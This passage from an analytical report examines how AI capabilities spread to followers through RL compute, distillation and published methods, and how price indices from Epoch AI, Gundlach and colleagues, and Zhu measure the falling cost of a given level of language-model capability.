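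Xiaomi's results support part of Ord's account. Its models generally used more tokens as their scores rose, even though Xiaomi penalised needlessly long answers. The Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, at a cost of about $183,000 a point. The Flash model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 at about $53,000 a point, but that model is smaller and started from a lower score.

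The pressure on followers may also ease. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months once it made up a large part of all training compute. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

### Private tasks and know-how

Leading developers keep their tasks and methods private, which is an obstacle in addition to computing power. Small details can matter a great deal. Khatri and colleagues raised one method's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer. Xiaomi found that its model gradually stopped using many of its experts during RL. In one layer, the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps, until Xiaomi froze the part of the model that chooses between experts.

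Such discoveries take many experiments. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours, four times as many as their longest run used. But they published what they learned, as Xiaomi did, so other developers need not repeat all of the work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) gives advice on how much compute to use for generating attempts.

Xiaomi also made some of the tasks public, releasing about 7,000 along with its training software. Without repetition, they would fill fewer than five steps of the Pro model's run, so they are more useful to small developers than to rivals of Xiaomi's size. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that generating tasks need not take much compute. Making the tasks for its original experiments took about 3,500 chip-hours and $2,800 in API fees, while running the experiments took about 48,000 chip-hours. But those were research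 experiments, and a task that takes little compute to generate may not teach a frontier model anything.

RL is also better suited than pretraining to the chips that Chinese developers can get. Generating attempts accounted for over 40% of Xiaomi's cost. This step consists of running a model, which Huawei's processors have handled better than training. In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai says it has adapted that model to seven Chinese chip platforms. Under the new US rule, a Chinese developer might still rent small, unconnected clusters. These could generate attempts too, though the developer would have to send them updated weights regularly.

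### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Whether a growing RL budget widens the gap between leaders and followers depends on what followers can copy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a leader spends 100 units of compute on a model and a follower has 10. Published methods let the follower match the leader's pretraining with a fifth of the compute. The follower might have to repeat the leader's RL in full, or distillation might cut the RL it needs tenfold.

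| RL's share of the leader's compute | Follower's need if it repeats the RL | Follower's need if distillation cuts RL tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8 units | 19.9 units |
| 10% | 28 units | 19 units |
| 50% | 60 units | 15 units |
| 90% | 92 units | 11 units |

When RL takes 50% of training compute, a follower that repeats the RL needs six times its budget, while one that distils needs 1.5 times. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the first will be a year behind and the second less than three months. A rising RL share therefore hurts followers that cannot distil. Followers that can distil benefit only if distillation cuts RL compute by a larger factor than published methods cut pretraining compute. If distillation only halved RL compute, the compute a follower needs would still rise from 2.3 times its budget at a 10% share to 3.5 times at a 50% share.

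Some models have needed very little RL after training on other models' outputs. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini, then used less than 0.01% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, trained on R1's outputs, used less than 1%, yet scored comparably to R1 and o1 on benchmarks.

DeepSeek transfers RL gains between its own models. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics and programming, with large amounts of RL. Models trained on the specialists' outputs did only slightly worse, and further RL closed the gap. This is easier than distilling a competitor's model, because DeepSeek had full access to the specialists.

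Xiaomi's small open model gives a better idea of the limits. The company took a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained it on text generated by MiMo models, and then gave it further RL.

| Test | Original model | After distillation | After RL | Distillation's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office software) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 81% |
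| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 39% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 18% |

Distillation provided most of the gain on two tests and much less on the others. Xiaomi did not test RL without distillation, so the results do not show how much RL the teacher's text replaced. They suggest that a follower without enough compute for its own RL would fall further behind on some skills than on others.

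### Estimating RL compute from outside

Rising RL compute is a plausible cause of slower diffusion, but outsiders can barely measure it. Epoch AI estimated that RL for R1, one of the best-documented reasoning models, cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek later put the cost at less than a third of that estimate. Estimates for closed models could be much further off.

RL compute cannot be inferred from benchmark scores, since a model that has learned from a stronger one can do well after very little RL. The published figures are also hard to compare, because some are in dollars and others in chip-hours or as a share of pretraining, and developers may differ on whether they count graders, failed runs or specialist models.

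Comparing one developer's reports over time avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek's post-training cost rose from 0.2% to more than 10% of its pretraining cost in a year, so at least one follower could afford a large increase. A rise in RL compute alone is therefore not a sign that diffusion is slowing. A stronger sign would be if followers' RL spending stopped growing while they fell further behind on long tasks, such as those in DeepSWE, but kept up on short ones. Long tasks use the most compute per attempt.

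## Falling prices for a given level of capability

Most people who use language models never train one or run its weights, so a capability reaches them when a company sells it at a price they can pay. Prices are the easiest part of diffusion to observe, because companies post them online and the Internet Archive keeps old copies. The price of any given level of capability has fallen for years. If new capabilities stayed expensive for longer than they used to, that would suggest fewer companies could supply them.

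### How a price index works

A researcher picks a benchmark and a score, such as the 64.8% that GPT-3.5 got on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researcher then finds the cheapest model that scores at least that well on each date. Epoch AI goes through models in order of release and keeps each one that costs less than every earlier model above the threshold. Companies charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes, so Epoch averages the two prices, giving the first three times the weight of the second. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

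log P = a − b t

P is the price, t is the time in years, and a is the starting level. The price falls by a factor of e^b each year. Epoch reports a rate only if at least four models lie on the path.

The table shows Epoch's path for GPT-3.5's score on MMLU.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
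| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell about 290-fold in 22 months, or between 21- and 22-fold a year. Other accounts of the same fall imply different rates. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) says it took approximately 18 months, which would mean 43-fold a year. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* says it took about two years, which would mean 17-fold. Epoch's fitted line falls about 16-fold a year, because the sudden drop to $2 in the first three months makes the line start near $10 instead of $20.

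OpenAI alone first cut the price 27-fold, in less than a year. Anthropic, Google and Meta then supplied the cheapest models, which cut the price another 11-fold. Both reductions made the capability easier to buy, but only the second shows that other developers could build it.

### Why estimates of the fall differ

Epoch found that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold when it used only data from 2024 onwards. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last, and that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. It excluded reasoning models because they generate far more tokens than other models, so their token prices understate the cost of using them.

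Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided that problem by calculating what it cost to run a whole benchmark. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. It then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂ t

The logit of a score s is log(s / (1 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in cost for a given score. The main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), but the interval included a rise.

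Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimated rates of price decline are lower than Epoch's. They count the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start after the earliest and perhaps steepest price cuts, and they include many more models per benchmark. The rate of decline also varied with the score achieved. On GPQA, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

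In September 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate that prices are falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) explains that the estimate measures the cost of completing tasks since 2023, using the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a different kind of index. Its purpose is to measure inflation across a whole market, as a statistical agency would, so it includes expensive models as well as the cheapest ones. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability, and estimated

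log p = α + β θ + δ_t

Here p is a model's price per token and θ is its capability. The coefficient β is how much more sellers charge for a more capable model, and δ_t is the price level in month t after allowing for capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, δ_t fell by about 40% (1.7-fold) a year. An index that followed the price of each existing model fell by only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, but they sell better models at similar prices.

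| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Which price it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Score on one benchmark | Cheapest token price, without reasoning models | November 2021–February 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Cost of running the benchmark | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Level of performance | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
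| Zhu | Combined capability score | Token prices across the market | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Averaging across the market only partly explains Zhu's slower rate. The lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by only 37% a year in Zhu's data, and the lowest price among models above the 75th percentile fell by 57%. One explanation is that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a level of capability, as the difference between high and low scores on GPQA suggests. Many of the models above Zhu's thresholds had capabilities that were no longer new.

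### What Zhu's data establish

The paper's first version, from August 2026, put the fall at about 52% a year. Zhu took August's prices directly from websites and earlier months' prices from archived pages. The median price of the 203 models that appeared in both July and August did not change, so the apparent fall in August came from the change of source. The November version uses data only through July and puts the fall at 40%.

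That figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that newer models had trained on their questions. Removing those six reduced the estimated fall from between 40% and 59% a year to between 29% and 32%, depending on how Zhu allowed for errors in the capability scores. The ranking of models barely changed, but the rate depends on the distances between models, which can change a great deal while the order stays the same.

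Zhu is most cautious about the price of a finished task and has withdrawn the August result on it. Of the three task-price indices in the November version, two rise and one falls, but each is uncertain enough that the true change could be in the opposite direction. The company Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu's data also include only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's study of task costs, too few to test Epoch's 13-fold estimate.

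### When tokens get cheaper but tasks do not

A buyer who repeats a task until the model succeeds pays, on average,

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

In an invented example, a company replaces an older model with a newer one that charges a fifth as much per token.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 150,000 |
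| Success rate | 50% | 75% |
| Cost per finished task | $0.40 | $0.40 |

The newer model is more capable and its tokens are 80% cheaper, so a token index would show a large fall in price. But the company still pays the same per finished task, because the model generates 7.5 times as many tokens per attempt.

Epoch checked for this problem in its earlier study and found that evaluation costs had fallen about as quickly as token prices. The largest difference was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level of performance on GPQA, where the evaluation cost fell 200-fold a year and the token price fell 400-fold. But this check is less useful for 2026 because the study excluded reasoning models.

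The cost of using the best model available has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks grew three- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires 100 times as many, the bill rises tenfold. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

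This increase does not necessarily make AI less affordable relative to the alternatives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that, on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human, and that this share has not grown. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often inherently take more steps, so further training may not shorten them much. Even so, a person or small company that could afford last year's best model at its highest setting may be unable to afford this year's. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best capabilities could become concentrated among users with large budgets.

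### What open weights do to prices

Competition among hosts holds down the price of an open-weight model and limits what closed developers can charge. Suppose that running a model costs a host $1 per million tokens. If ten hosts offer it, one that charges $5 will lose customers to one that charges $1.50. A closed developer with an equally capable model then has to cut its price or offer something that the hosts do not. If the hosted model's developer had kept its weights private, it could have charged $5 until another company matched the model.

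Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much competition contributes to falling prices by comparing open-weight models with all models. They assumed that prices of open-weight models stay close to computing costs, so a faster fall among closed models would reflect shrinking profit margins. The cost of reaching a given level of performance on GPQA fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models and 5.3-fold for all models. On competition mathematics, it fell 4.7-fold and 11.7-fold. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the contribution of competition is unclear. Epoch found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained falling prices.

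Particular price cuts are somewhat stronger evidence. *Prices Tumble*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that OpenAI cut its token prices by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, and listed open models among the causes. In Zhu's index, about a third of the fall in February 2025 came from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. But 43% of the larger fall that September came from GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. Closed developers can therefore lower the price of a capability that no open-weight model has reached, although competition from open models gives them a reason to do so.

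Strong competition between developers can have a similar effect. Stanford HAI (2026) counted six companies in the top tier of Arena's rankings in March 2026, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and thought this was shifting competition towards cost and reliability. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Freezes are weaker evidence of competition than cuts, because companies rarely change the price of an existing model.

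Delays in publishing weights should therefore affect prices. No other host can undercut Z.ai on GLM-5.4, for example, until Z.ai posts the weights. The delay will make little difference to buyers if a downloadable model of similar ability is already cheap. But if the delayed model is the best open one, they may pay the developer's price for months longer.

### Prices in 2026

Prices have fallen more slowly since the end of 2025, at least on Zhu's index. The index rose by an estimated 5% between January and July 2026, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. This pause in the decline came before the US rule on rented computing power and the newest safeguards against distillation, so neither can have caused it.

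It is weak evidence of a slowdown because the index moves in jumps. Half of its total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when strong, cheap models first appeared in the data. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026, too late for competition between the model's hosts to have much effect on the index, which ends that month.

Prices of the most expensive models had shown little downward trend even before then. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models into price tiers and tracks their token prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and about every 1.6 years in the middle tier, but flagship prices followed no clear trend. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. Du's tiers do not hold capability fixed, so these trends do not measure how quickly flagship capabilities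 became cheaper. They show that buyers of the newest models have not benefited from falling prices the way buyers of the cheapest ones have.

Improvements in chips can also lower prices. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A host that gained the full benefit could cut its prices by a third each year without any improvement in models. That is most of the 40% annual fall that Zhu measured, so a price index could fall steadily even if no new company had acquired a capability. Prices can also stay high while diffusion continues, if customers want more computing power than hosts can supply. Epoch AI said in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

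Chinese developers' prices may soon provide a more specific signal. If Moonshot loses the computing power it rents abroad, it will have less capacity to sell, and a price rise on an unchanged model would suggest that the shortage was affecting buyers. Prices at other companies that host Kimi K3 would be a useful comparison, since the US rule does not stop non-Chinese hosts from using Nvidia chips. If only Moonshot's price rose, the capability itself would be no harder to buy.

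### Capabilities without a public price

Prices indicate who can buy a capability, but not who can build or run it. Sales can also stop while the list price stays the same. During the American export order of June 2026, nobody could buy Claude Fable 5. An index based on monthly list prices could easily miss such an interruption.

Buyers of the same model can also get different capabilities, since ordinary customers get a version with safeguards that block some hacking requests. The restricted and unrestricted versions would have the same price in an index, and probably the same capability score, since most public benchmarks do not test the restricted skills.

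Some capabilities are not on general sale. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so its hacking skills had no public price. Someone tracking only prices would have seen no change when the model appeared, even though the frontier had advanced and most buyers could not use the new capabilities.

GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so by that narrow measure the skill became available to anyone who could run Z.ai's model or rent it from a host. A price index would show the skill spreading only from the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights, and would miss the earlier months when only selected customers had access to it.

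Researchers could record when a developer first demonstrates each capability, when anyone can buy it, and when it becomes cheap. A growing delay between the first two dates would show that developers were holding back their strongest models for longer. Measuring this delay requires evaluators to test restricted models, as CAISI did with Mythos Preview, and to publish the results.

### How long a new capability stays expensive

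Prices for old capabilities can keep falling while new ones spread more slowly. Suppose a developer introduces a model at $10 per million tokens, competitors match it four months later, and the price of that capability then falls tenfold a year. The developer later introduces a stronger model, also at $10, which competitors take ten months to match. During those ten months, a price index for the older capability shows no slowdown, but buyers of the stronger model pay $10 for six months longer than buyers of the first model did.

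A better measure is how long a new level of capability takes to become much cheaper. The table, based on Epoch's GPQA data, shows how long it took for any model to match a record-setting model at a tenth or less of that model's original price.

| Record-setting model | Release | Price per million tokens | First match at a tenth of the price | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | Claude 3 Haiku, $0.50 | 11.7 |
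| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | Phi-4, $0.12 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | Phi-4, $0.12 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 | DeepSeek-V3, $0.48 | 6.2 |

The wait seems to have halved, but this may be a coincidence. The last three waits all ended in December 2024, when Microsoft released Phi-4 and DeepSeek released V3 within two weeks of each other, so record-setting models that had come out later had shorter waits. GPT-4's score of 33% was also not difficult to match, since guessing would earn 25%. For reasoning models, the test would need to compare the cost of finished tasks instead of tokens.

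As with the lag, waits for prices to fall should be counted even if they have not ended, because a wait that is already the longest on record is a warning that diffusion may be slowing. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier notes that reasoning models often do better when more is spent on running them, while the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. Evaluators who spend heavily on testing a model today may therefore find a capability that will soon be cheap, and can start timing its fall in price from then.

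GPT-6.2 Astra would be a good test case because it and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest scores on Epoch's general index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its capabilities become cheap as quickly as those of the four models in the table did, another model should match GPT-6.2 Astra at a tenth of the cost per task between late May and late December 2027. If none has done so by the end of 2027, buyers will be waiting longer for new capabilities to become cheap than they did in 2023 and 2024, however far the price of older ones has fallen.
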